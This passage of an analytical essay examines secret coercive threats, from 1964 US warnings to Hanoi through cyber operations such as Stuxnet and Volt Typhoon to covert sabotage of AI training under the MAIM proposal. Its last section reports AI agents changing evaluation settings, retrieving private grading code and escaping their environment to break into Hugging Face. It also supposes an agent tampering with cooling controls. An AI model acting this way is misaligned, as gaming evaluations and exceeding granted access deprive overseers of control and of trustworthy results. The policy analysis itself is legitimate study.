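Seaborn's two meetings are the best evidence for this second explanation. In June he doubted that Hanoi believed the Americans would attack the North. By August the Americans had attacked, Pham expected more attacks, and the city was digging shelters. Hanoi had much better reason to believe the threat, yet it moved no closer to accepting the demand. Pham had also given reasons for refusing and stated his own terms, which people don't usually do when they haven't understood a message.

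The open bombing that followed supports the same conclusion. From March 1965 the United States publicly bombed North Vietnam for more than three years, with some pauses, and Hanoi did not abandon the war. This evidence is imperfect because the bombing increased slowly and American demands were still not always clear. When Seaborn visited in March 1965, a North Vietnamese colonel told him that his message contained nothing new. From this and other conversations, Seaborn gathered that Hanoi thought the American government knew it had lost and was bombing to improve its bargaining position.

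Mendenhall's ultimatum would have been much clearer than anything Seaborn delivered, but it demanded even more. It would have given Hanoi a week to end all armed resistance in the South. American officials studying the problem that spring were not sure that Hanoi could call off the war even if it wanted to. If it could not, Hanoi would have been unable to comply, however clearly it understood the message.

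The American threats of 1964 probably failed mainly because they demanded too much of Hanoi, at least in the case of Seaborn's messages. Better signalling could have made the raids and Barrel Roll easier to understand, but it is hard to see why it would have made Hanoi comply. The evidence from 1969 is thinner. Even if Soviet leaders had understood the alert perfectly, Nixon was asking them to force an ally to compromise on its main war aim, and that ally could turn to China for help.

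The Americans might have made more progress by demanding less. Paul Kreisberg, a State Department official who reviewed the Seaborn conversations in November 1965, thought the tone of the June meeting gave some hope that another discussion could lead towards concrete talks. Pham had said the South could stay neutral as long as its people wished, and that he was in no hurry to reunify the country. He may not have meant it, but by the time Seaborn next saw him, Washington and Hanoi were arguing about the Gulf of Tonkin.

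## Have threats backed by hidden cyber intrusions been understood?

Pham Van Dong had no trouble naming the government behind the commandos on his border, but a government hit by a cyberattack may need months to learn who did it, or even that it was attacked. In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, Borghard and Lonergan (2017) are mostly doubtful that a state can coerce anyone with such attacks alone.

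Researchers have tested cyber operations against four requirements of ordinary coercion, which Passchier (2020) lists as costs and benefits, credibility, communication and reassurance. Communication causes the most obvious difficulty. An intruder has to hide to get in, and the damage often looks like a fault. Even a victim who suspects an attack may not be able to trace it. A sender that announces the attack beforehand might lose its access.

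The harm may also be too small to make the target give in. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours, partly by working the switches by hand. Wilde describes Russia's long cyber campaign against Ukraine as an attempt to wear down popular and political will by attacking civilian infrastructure. Ukraine did not give in, and Russia invaded in 2022.

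Erica Lonergan, who co-wrote the 2017 article as Erica Borghard, has since compared cyber operations with other means of coercion. Lonergan and Poznansky (2023), in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, point out that sanctions, bombing and open military threats usually fail to coerce too. Leaders try cyber operations partly because the alternatives require too great a sacrifice. But a target that realises this will doubt the sender's resolve, much as O'Rourke argued about covert action in general.

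Michael Fischerkeller, whose argument Lonergan (2022) summarises, is more hopeful. He expects rivals that are constantly inside each other's networks to learn, through tacit bargaining, which behaviour each will accept. That might eventually produce the conventions that cyber conflict lacks, but it would still be a slow way to communicate a specific demand with a short deadline.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the best-known act of cyber sabotage, was probably never meant to communicate anything. The malicious program damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. The United States and Israel reportedly built it, though neither has officially acknowledged it.

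One version of Stuxnet closed valves so that pressure built up inside Iran's centrifuges, and a later version changed the speed of their rotors. Ralph Langner, a German engineer who analysed the code, found that the first version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back to the operators in a loop during the attack. He thought the attackers could have wrecked many machines at once but chose to wear them out slowly.

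David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the planners wanted the Iranian engineers to blame themselves, and for a while the engineers apparently did. Iran dismissed some staff and posted others in the plant to report by radio what they saw, because it no longer trusted its instruments.

Iran knew its adversaries wanted it to suspend enrichment, which the UN Security Council had demanded since 2006. But as long as the breakdowns looked like the result of bad parts or workmanship, Iranian leaders had no reason to connect them with that demand, so they could not comply in order to stop the damage.

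Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz, and a Belarusian security company found it in June 2010. That November, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had damaged a limited number of centrifuges. Iran could now interpret the sabotage as pressure, but it could also study the code and block it. Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges and went on to install many more. It accepted limits on enrichment in 2015, after years of sanctions and open negotiation. Stuxnet delayed enrichment, perhaps by a year or so, but it had to be disguised to do this, so it could not coerce Iran until the operation was nearly over.

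### Geneva, December 2024

China's intrusions into American infrastructure are a better test, because Chinese officials seem to have explained them in private. Security researchers call the group responsible Volt Typhoon. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley 2026) dates its first intrusions, in Guam and on the American mainland, to mid-2021. In May 2023 Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. Unlike Stuxnet, the intrusions weren't causing damage yet.

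Chinese officials had usually blamed the hacks of U.S. infrastructure on a criminal gang or accused the Americans of imagining them. In December 2024, a few weeks before President Biden left office, delegations from the two countries met for half a day in Geneva. The *Wall Street Journal* described the meeting the following April in *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (2025), citing unnamed current and former American officials.

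Nate Fick, the American ambassador-at-large for cyberspace, led the meeting of about a dozen people, including officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies. The Americans said that China did not seem to understand how dangerous it was to plant hackers in civilian infrastructure, or how far Washington would regard it as an act of war. They also wanted to convey their doubts that Xi Jinping and his commanders fully knew what the hackers were doing.

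Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's foreign ministry, then indicated that the intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan. Neither he nor his colleagues said outright that China was responsible. A former American official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but said most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan.

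None of the published accounts quotes a sentence of Wang's, and the admission came to sound more definite as others repeated the story. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* says the Chinese officials "confirmed" the attacks. Taiwan News is closer to the original account, saying the officials tacitly acknowledged them. Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (2025) is the closest of the three.

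The two governments have confirmed much less than the unnamed officials reported:

| Claim | Unnamed American officials | American government | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese officials discussed the intrusions in Geneva | Yes | The State Department did not comment on the meeting | The embassy in Washington did not answer specific questions |
| China was behind them | They inferred it from Wang's remarks | Says so publicly | Denies it |
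| They were connected with Taiwan | Wang made the connection | Says they were preparation for a future conflict | Rejects the report |

The last entry rests on a headline that a reader posted under Schneier's article. The headline, from the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, says the foreign ministry refuted the claim that Beijing had attacked the United States over Taiwan, and calls the claim a "distortion of facts".

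### What was Wang asking for?

If the officials described the meeting accurately, the Americans learned who was responsible and what the dispute was about, but not exactly what China wanted. Wang may have been attempting compellence, by suggesting that the intrusions were a response to American support for Taiwan and would end if Washington reduced it. To comply, Washington would have needed some idea of how much support was too much. Or he may have been attempting deterrence, by warning that China would use its access if the United States joined a war over the island. In that case Washington would not have had to change anything immediately. Most of the Americans took him to mean the second, which was easier to convey with a hint.

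They also had to decide whether Wang spoke for his government. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told the *Journal* that an official would probably say such a thing, even privately, only if instructed from the top. If so, Wang had also answered the Americans' doubts about what Xi knew. Biden's White House and Donald Trump's transition team both received detailed summaries, so the warning also reached the people about to take office.

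The intrusions themselves were probably not a signal, since a government that wanted the Americans to notice its hackers would be unlikely to hide them so carefully. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, reports findings from Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen. The hackers route their work through chains of compromised routers and other devices, and they can build a new chain in less than two minutes. A session lasts about four hours on average, and they clean up extensively afterwards.

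It seems more likely that Beijing wanted a weapon for wartime, then used it as a threat once the Americans had discovered it. That would avoid the usual drawback of revealing a secret capability, because Wang gave away no access that American investigators didn't already know about, and the hackers kept finding new ways in. Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims and does not think it has seen everything. American officials therefore had good reason to believe that China could carry out the threat, whatever they thought of its willingness to do so.

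The warning has had no visible effect on American policy towards Taiwan. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved arms sales to the island worth about $11 billion, which suggests the warning has not compelled the United States to reduce its support. Whether it would deter the United States from joining a war over Taiwan is untested, because no such war has happened.

### Trump and Xi

The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters on the flight home that he had raised cyberattacks and that Xi had talked about American attacks on China. "What they do, we do too," Trump said. He did not name a specific operation.

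Trump's answer shows how a target can receive a message and later treat the intrusion behind it as ordinary spying. In Geneva, Fick's delegation had concentrated on Volt Typhoon, which it considered an unacceptable provocation. It had largely set aside Salt Typhoon, a separate Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies, because that resembled the United States' own spying. Trump talked about both countries spying "like hell", as if there were no difference. He may have understood the difference and preferred not to quarrel in public. Thomas Wright, who had worked on Biden's National Security Council, took the remark at face value and thought it would embolden China, according to Raw Story's *Trump sent a dangerous signal that 'imperils Americans'*.

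Noury's *China fires verbal warning shot at US over Taiwan* (2026) reports that Xi warned Trump on the same visit that a misstep over Taiwan could push their countries towards direct confrontation. He apparently did so without mentioning the hackers. Vish's *Cyber Redlines and China* (2026) had predicted that he would not bring them up, and CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found that the summit touched only lightly on AI and cyber competition. Neither government has published anything that repeats the connection Wang made.

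Beijing still publicly denies everything and makes a similar accusation of its own. Feng (2026) reports in *China rejects US cyber smear* that in August foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused the American National Security Agency of breaking into China's National Time Service Center and preparing to disrupt it, and complained that Washington had never responded. If the accusation is true, Chinese officials have had even less explanation of the American intrusion than the Americans had of Volt Typhoon. In September, according to Stan (2026) in *What the US-China AI talks are really about*, Washington reportedly planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks at the next summit. Volt Typhoon was still active in October.

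### Warnings to Moscow, 2016

American officials have also tried to use private warnings against hackers. In the spring of 2016, Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic Party. That summer WikiLeaks published them, and Russian hackers probed American states' voter registration systems. The Obama administration sent Moscow at least four private warnings before the presidential election.

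| Date | Channel | Message | Russian response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | CIA director John Brennan telephoned Alexander Bortnikov, head of the security service FSB | Interference would damage relations and outrage American voters | Bortnikov denied it but promised to tell Putin |
| 5 September | Obama spoke to Putin at a summit in Hangzhou | Stop, or face serious consequences | Putin reportedly demanded proof and accused Washington of meddling in Russia |
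| 7 October | National security adviser Susan Rice gave the Russian ambassador a message for Putin | A further warning | No public account |
| 31 October | A text over a line built for preventing nuclear accidents | Hacking of election systems from servers in Russia was unacceptable | Moscow confirmed receipt the next day and denied the charge after the election |

Brennan described his call in testimony to Congress, and Obama described his conversation at a press conference that December. Much of the rest comes from the *Washington Post*'s 2017 reporting, which relied heavily on unnamed officials.

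The Russians almost certainly understood who was threatening them and why. They knew much less about the penalty, because the administration had not settled on one. The demand itself could be read narrowly or broadly. Obama said afterwards that he had worried most about hackers interfering with the vote count, and that he had seen no further tampering with the election process after he spoke to Putin. If the demand was only to leave the count alone, Russia complied, though nobody has shown that it ever intended to alter votes.

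On the broader reading, Russia refused. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2020 that after the warnings Russia kept releasing stolen emails, spreading propaganda through false accounts and penetrating state election systems. The committee said the warnings might or might not have restrained Russia.

After the election, Obama expelled 35 Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions. He also approved a less visible response. The *Post* reported in December 2017 that the United States planned to put code in sensitive Russian systems where the Russians were bound to find it, as a reminder of what American hackers could reach. The paper had earlier described implants that the United States could trigger in a later confrontation, a project that was still being planned when Obama left office. It isn't clear how far the two reports describe the same operation.

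Leaving code for the target to find is an attempt to make the threat visible, but a Russian analyst who found it would have had to decide whether the Americans had meant it to be found or just hidden it badly. The reports mention no accompanying demand, and since the election was over, the code could only have served as a warning about the future. There is no public evidence that the Russians found it or that it changed anything they did.

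### Messages to the people at the keyboards, 2018

US Cyber Command, the military organisation that conducts American cyber operations, began contacting Russian operatives in October 2018, before the November congressional elections. It used email, texts, direct messages and pop-up windows to make clear that it knew their real names and to tell them not to interfere in other countries' affairs. Its targets included the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran false social media accounts aimed at Americans.

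The *New York Times* reported the campaign that month and said the messages contained no direct threat. The recipients could still guess what might happen to them, because the Justice Department had indicted thirteen Russians connected with the company in February. On election day Cyber Command cut off the company's internet access. Trump confirmed in 2020 that he had authorised that attack.

This message was unusually easy to understand because the sender reached identifiable people, proved that it knew who they were and told them what to stop doing. Two people familiar with the operation told the *Post* that it had alarmed some of the company's managers so much that they started looking for an informer among their staff. The Federal News Agency, a Russian outlet linked to the company, said the attack had disabled some of its equipment but had failed.

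It is harder to show that anyone stopped working. The company briefly lost its connection around the vote, which was useful whether or not the messages had frightened anyone. People linked to it were running new false accounts before the 2020 election. As with the rocket scientists in Egypt, the warning went to employees, who could resign, rather than to the officials and financiers, who could close the operation or replace anyone who left.

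### Counting concessions

A few well-known cases cannot establish how often such threats work. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness have tried to find out by cataloguing cyber operations between rival states. In their book *Cyber Strategy* (2018) and its dataset, they count an operation as successful coercion if the target concedes by changing its behaviour in the way the attacker wanted.

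One version of the dataset covers 272 operations between 2000 and 2016. Of these, 148 involved spying, 89 involved disruption such as blocking a website, and 35 involved more serious damage. Only 11 of the 272, about 4 per cent, seem to have produced even a temporary concession, and the attacker had usually also applied diplomatic, economic or military pressure.

That rate probably makes cyber threats look less effective than they are, because it includes many operations, such as spying, that threatened nobody. But even if all 11 concessions came from the 124 operations that weren't spying, the rate for those would be only about 9 per cent. Comparisons with other forms of coercion don't help much either. Comment Central's *Cyber Strategy*, a hostile review of the book, complains that the book discusses success rates for those other forms, including 7 per cent for terrorism, but ignores how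 controversial the figures are.

Researchers who code cases also have to decide what counts as a concession. *On Cyber Coercion* (Sharp 2017) examines the attack on Sony Pictures in November 2014. Hackers destroyed company data, leaked emails and demanded that Sony withdraw a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader. After they threatened violence against cinemas, the big American chains dropped the film, and on 17 December Sony cancelled its release. Two days later the FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it, and President Obama said that Sony had made a mistake. The film came out at Christmas, online and in about 300 cinemas. The hackers got the concession they demanded for about a week, but they had needed to threaten bombings as well as hack the company.

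The larger problem is that researchers can only count what becomes public. Newer datasets have the same problem. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, by Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, uses a European repository that grows every day but also draws on open sources. A government that gives in to a secret threat wants to hide its retreat, and the state that made the threat may have promised to help hide it. Robert Kennedy's promise to remove American missiles from Turkey stayed officially secret for many years, so a researcher coding the Cuban missile crisis in 1965 would have recorded no American concession on those missiles.

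If successful threats stay hidden more often than failed ones, the recorded success rate could be far too low. Suppose states make 100 secret cyber threats and 20 work. If the public learns about one in ten of the successes and half of the failures, a dataset will contain 2 successes and 40 failures, which gives a success rate of about 5 per cent instead of the true 20 per cent.

Some failures also go unrecorded because the targets never recognise the threats. If there were another 200 of these, the true rate would fall to about 7 per cent. Barrel Roll would have counted as one for its first month, before Hanoi distinguished the American strikes in Laos from the Lao ones.

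## What would a secret demand to halt AI training have to say?

The public record contains no secret threats against another country's AI training, but some strategists expect governments to make them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and argued that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now heads AI at Meta. In their view, a state whose AI far surpassed everyone else's could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of such an AI could get everyone killed, so rivals have reason to disable the project in either case.

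The main worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

The paper's example of an escalation ladder starts with spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings. Covert sabotage comes next, such as degrading a training run or making its chips fail more often. The higher steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then physical attacks, and finally broader hostilities, which may include threats to targets unrelated to AI. The paper calls disabling a rival's project "maiming" it, and says that "each side's readiness to maim must be common knowledge", so that nobody misreads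 an attack and escalates needlessly.

### Why covert sabotage needs a message

Hendrycks and colleagues also note that training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which makes many cyberattacks hard to tell apart from ordinary failures. This helps a saboteur who only wants to cause delay, but developers who blame their own methods for a disappointing model won't know that anyone is demanding they stop.

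A general warning could help a little. If a government warns its rival that it will sabotage any project it considers dangerous, without saying when or how, engineers whose run then fails will suspect sabotage sooner. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) go further and say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it doesn't know who the saboteur might be.

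A general warning is probably enough for deterrence, since a company that expects half its biggest runs to fail may decide not to start one. But a target with a run already under way has to know what to stop, which a general warning doesn't specify. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if all other communication has failed, early escalations "themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed". North Vietnam received that sort of message in 1964 and understood the raids as an attack rather than a demand. A state that wants covert sabotage to halt a run would therefore have to explain its demand privately.

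### A model demand

Here is an invented example of such a message, which a trusted official might read aloud to the target's head of government:

> We caused the cooling failure at your northern data centre on 3 March. Nobody may finish the model that was training there, at that site or anywhere else. Until our governments agree otherwise, no company under your authority may train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, counting every stage of training. Smaller models and services to customers may continue. Training must stop by noon on 20 March. At that hour, switch off the east hall for six hours, so that we know you have decided. By 27 March, let an inspector we both accept confirm what the other chips are doing. If you do this, we will leave the site, its power supply and its staff alone, hold our own companies to the same limit, and never mention this message. If training continues,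 we will disable it again. Our ambassador can answer questions.

This demand is much more exact than anything Seaborn took to Hanoi, but the two governments could still disagree about most of it. Even its first sentence needs proof, and that proof might reveal how the sender got in.

The demand would have to specify which training run must stop. The sender could name the building, but the company could copy the half-trained model and continue training it elsewhere. Using the project's internal name would be precise but might expose a spy. Forbidding one company to finish one model also leaves its competitors free to overtake it. The draft therefore covers every company under the target's authority, which turns a narrow demand into a demand for a national policy.

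The sender could demand that a company stop a training run for good, pause it, or keep its training under a cap. A company that stops a run for good loses most of what it has spent. A pause is easier to accept because the company keeps its saved copies of the model, but those copies also let it resume within hours. The sender could demand that the company delete them, but would have no good way of knowing that none survived. A cap lets ordinary business continue, but the sender has to specify the limit.

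Another problem with a pause is that researchers who can't train a larger model can still look for better algorithms, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. When the pause ends, the researchers can use everything they have found and may nearly catch up with where they would have been without it. A sender could demand an end to that research too, but that would mean trying to stop people from having new ideas.

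The demand has to say by when training must stop, so the sender has to know how far the run has got. Suppose the run needs 90 days, the fault stopped it on day 50, and the engineers restart it a week later from a copy saved on day 49. The remaining 41 days will end on 20 April, more than three weeks after the inspection, so the sender has time to strike again. If the fault came on day 80 instead and the last copy was from day 79, the run would finish on 21 March, six days before the inspector arrived. It is also not obvious what counts as finishing, because developers continue to improve a model after the long first stage of training.

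*What will the sender refrain from?* In the draft, the sender promises not to attack one site or its staff. It doesn't promise to stop spying, because it needs spies to check compliance, and the target may not see much difference between an intruder who is checking and one who is preparing to sabotage. The sender's promise to observe the same limit probably matters more to the target, whose greatest fear about halting is that its rival will carry on.

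### Where would the limit be?

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers the proposal's main weakness to be the lack of a clear red line that outsiders can monitor. Progress towards fully automated AI research is gradual, so a developer can take many small steps without any one of them seeming to justify an attack. Progress is also general, and a company that trains a better programming model will probably get a better AI researcher too, even if it wasn't trying to. Wildeford and Delaney make a similar point in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, arguing that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch is in nuclear deterrence.

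Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they did specify a red line, which is a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation of AIs fully autonomously. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. Governments can start with an ambiguous line and clarify it in continuing talks. They agree that some terms, such as "AGI" (AI that matches human abilities), are too vague to be useful.

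The argument for keeping a red line ambiguous is fairly convincing for deterrence, because a state that doesn't know where the line is can stay well back from it. But a state told to halt has to decide which computers to turn off, and it will want to turn off as few as possible. The proposed red line, fully autonomous AI research, would also be hard to use in an ultimatum, because a company could leave a few people nominally in charge of its AI systems and say, perhaps sincerely, that the research wasn't fully autonomous.

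In November 2026, some AI developers began trying to state their own limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, then called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

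To calculate it, testers show the model text it has not seen and record the probability *p* that it gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. For *N* such pieces,

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would forbid any perplexity below a certain number.

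Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a useful measure while many other tests became obsolete, and that its fall has accompanied progress in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Another advantage is that loss captures gains in efficiency that a limit on computation would miss, since the draft demand's 10²⁷ operations would produce a more capable model each year as algorithms improved.

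In December, Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the equivalent figures for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it alone. In Lorica's summary of the objections, developers under such a limit could use the time to find better ways to train models, and would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Loss does not measure that stage. Lorica cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

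In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

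Larsen and colleagues show how a developer might cheat. A very capable model could remain useful without the letter Z, but giving Z no chance of appearing would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that, but a developer could cheat more subtly. The developers of the model with a perplexity of 8 could make it give a one-in-a-billion probability to the correct continuation 1 per cent of the time. Its loss would rise from 2.08 to 2.27 and its perplexity to about 9.6. It would then pass under a rule that forbade scores below 9, although it might be just as useful as before. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, provided that competent auditors can read the training code and data.

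A coercing government would have to choose a threshold without that sort of access.

| Possible threshold | What a foreign government could see | How a company could observe it and still advance |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | A rough estimate from chips, power and heat | Better algorithms, or several runs that it counts separately |
| Perplexity | Nothing, unless the company publishes it or a spy obtains it | More reinforcement learning, or a spoiled score |
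| Scores on capability tests | Results for released models only | Keeping the best model unreleased |
| AI systems doing AI research alone | Very little without a source inside | Leaving a few people nominally in charge |

Computation is probably the best of these for a secret demand, although it is far from the best measure of danger. The company knows how much it has used, and the sender can guess. Even friendly companies have not yet agreed on a number for their preferred measure. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

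### How would the sender know?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments watching each other's AI projects are likely to misjudge them. Washington might mistakenly sabotage a Chinese chip stockpile meant for a national cloud computing service, or it might miss a real breakthrough because chips and data centres are only rough guides to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model it had developed for much less than American companies were spending. Spies would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and each side could reasonably suspect the other's spies of stealing its methods.

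Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this but say that it applies to any race for superintelligence, since a government with poor information might attack too early whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. MIRI worries that a recursion might be too quick to detect, but they think it would take months or years, and they expect inspections to give governments better information. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a policy, but it is less help to a government that has just issued a secret ultimatum. If that government can't tell whether its target has complied, it may punish a target that did.

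Inspection would be the obvious remedy. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of maiming gives a state leverage to demand it, and they hope that AI systems will eventually inspect data centres and report only whether the owners are keeping to their declared limits. MIRI finds the argument circular, because a government needs inspections to know when its threat applies but can get them only by making an effective threat. MIRI sees one way out, threatening things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, but warns that states would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

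Secrecy makes inspection even harder, because employees notice inspectors and ask why they have come. The sender might have to accept weaker proof. A satellite can probably show that a building has stopped giving off heat, and the company can explain the shutdown by announcing maintenance, as Taiwan's nuclear institute did when it shut down its reactor in 1977. But this proof works only if the target turns the machines off altogether, because a data centre that answers customers' questions all day might look much the same from orbit as one that is training a new model.

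MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A foreign government could monitor that more easily, but the target would have to give up far more. Hanoi's response in 1964 suggests that the target might refuse a demand that large even if the demand were clear.

### Is stopping better than being stopped?

Several critics doubt that sabotage could do enough harm to make a threat of it effective. MIRI notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can restore the last good copy. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that the essay describes, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept going at a slower pace. Neither sabotage nor even air strikes had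 halted AI development in any game the author had seen, though he acknowledges that the sample is small.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, raise a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state that halts its programme suffers "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because it loses the programme either way. By Schelling's logic such a threat would fail, because a threat works only if the target can save something by giving in.

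In the earlier example, the target lost 40 by halting and 100 if the sender carried out its threat. Suppose instead that sabotage would destroy only the run, a loss of 40, or delay it, a loss of 10. The table shows how likely the target must think an attack is before it should yield to different demands. These figures are also invented.

| Demand | If sabotage would destroy the run (loss 40) | If sabotage would only delay it (loss 10) |
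|---|---|---|
| Halt alone (loss 40) | No reason to yield | No reason to yield |
| Accept a cap (loss 15) | Above 37.5% | No reason to yield |
| Halt together with the sender (loss 5) | Above 12.5% | Above 50% |

The sender can therefore ask for less, offer to halt as well, or threaten to attack more than the training run. The last option is risky for a sender that wants to stay hidden, since a threat to bomb the data centre or attack the power grid commits it to an act it couldn't easily deny. The threat might not be believed either. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a 2018 American nuclear policy document allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might accept the risk of American superintelligence rather than risk nuclear retaliation, and Washington might expect this and dismiss a genuine Chinese threat as a bluff.

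Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The threat would push its developers away from the most dangerous methods and make them spend money on protection. If they still pressed on, their rivals would know what they were dealing with. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would pursue superintelligence at all costs if it expected a response that kept escalating. Delaying the developers and changing their methods could be valuable, but the draft message demands a halt. Hendrycks and Khoja may well be right that no state would pursue superintelligence at all costs, but that depends on the upper part of the escalation ladder, where the attacks are no longer covert.

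### A company's run and a government's decision

The draft message goes to a head of government, but most frontier training takes place in private companies, and the government may need a legal reason to stop it. If the government tells the executives about the threat, they may tell their lawyers and investors. If it doesn't, they may fight the order in court or ask for an explanation that the government can't give.

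The government also needs the company's help to find out whether the threat is real. Only the company's engineers can confirm the details of the cooling failure, and once they see those details in a foreign government's message, they will know why the run stopped. A demand to Beijing might stay secret for longer than the same demand to Washington because, as AI Frontiers notes, China's leading companies have close ties to the government and must assist it when asked.

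Some AI executives might not mind a government order to halt training. Constantin reports that OpenAI argues for shared rules partly so that a cautious company doesn't fall behind the others. An order that stopped every domestic company at once would solve much of that problem, though it wouldn't stop foreign competitors. Officials might be more reluctant than the companies. MIRI suggests that governments may let their companies press ahead on superintelligence because they fear any interference would ruin their chance of winning.

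A sender that threatened the company directly would avoid the head of government but could get only a smaller concession, because executives can stop their own training run but can't promise a limit for their competitors. The executives would probably report the threat to the government anyway, as Heidi Goercke did in Basel.

### Faults and halts with other causes

Unlike Iran's engineers, AI developers now have to consider that a fault may come from their own AI agents. These agents carry out long tasks on their own and do much of the work inside the companies, and they sometimes do things nobody asked for. OpenAI says that on 19 July 2026 five of its agents ran commands on its research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes another incident that summer, in which OpenAI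 agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The altered settings belonged to an evaluation, but an agent with that kind of access could presumably spoil a training run too. Suppose the engineers in the example find that one of their own agents changed the cooling controls. The agent may have been pursuing its own goal, or a foreign hacker may have slipped it an instruction, and the access log could look the same either way. Managers might prefer to blame a foreign government even if the agent acted on its own, and a real saboteur would be happy for them to blame the agent. The target could ask the sender about the fault privately, perhaps over the AI incident channel, but a suspected saboteur's denial wouldn't do much to establish the cause.

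A halt is just as ambiguous to the state that demanded it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. He said the purpose was to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the decision. Nothing suggests that a foreign government was involved. But if one had secretly demanded a halt that autumn, it would have been tempted to believe its demand had worked, and a company that had given in would probably have made much the same announcement. OpenAI's earlier pause could have misled a coercer in the same way. According to Constantin, the company says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its restricted training environment.

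A company that was going to pause training anyway could also let its government present the pause as a concession and collect whatever the sender had promised in return. Or the pause might be a form of resistance, since a company that stops for six weeks to improve its security may be closing the gaps the sender had planned to use.

Even a genuine halt of that kind might gain the sender very little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The company's smaller experiments continued during the delay.

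The draft message specifies when to switch off the east hall, and for how long, so that the sender can tell compliance from coincidence. Companies pause training for many reasons, but hardly any would lead one to switch off a particular hall at noon on a particular day for exactly six hours. If the hall shut down on schedule, the sender could be fairly sure that someone with authority had read the message and chosen to respond. The sender would still have to find out whether the training run had moved to another building.

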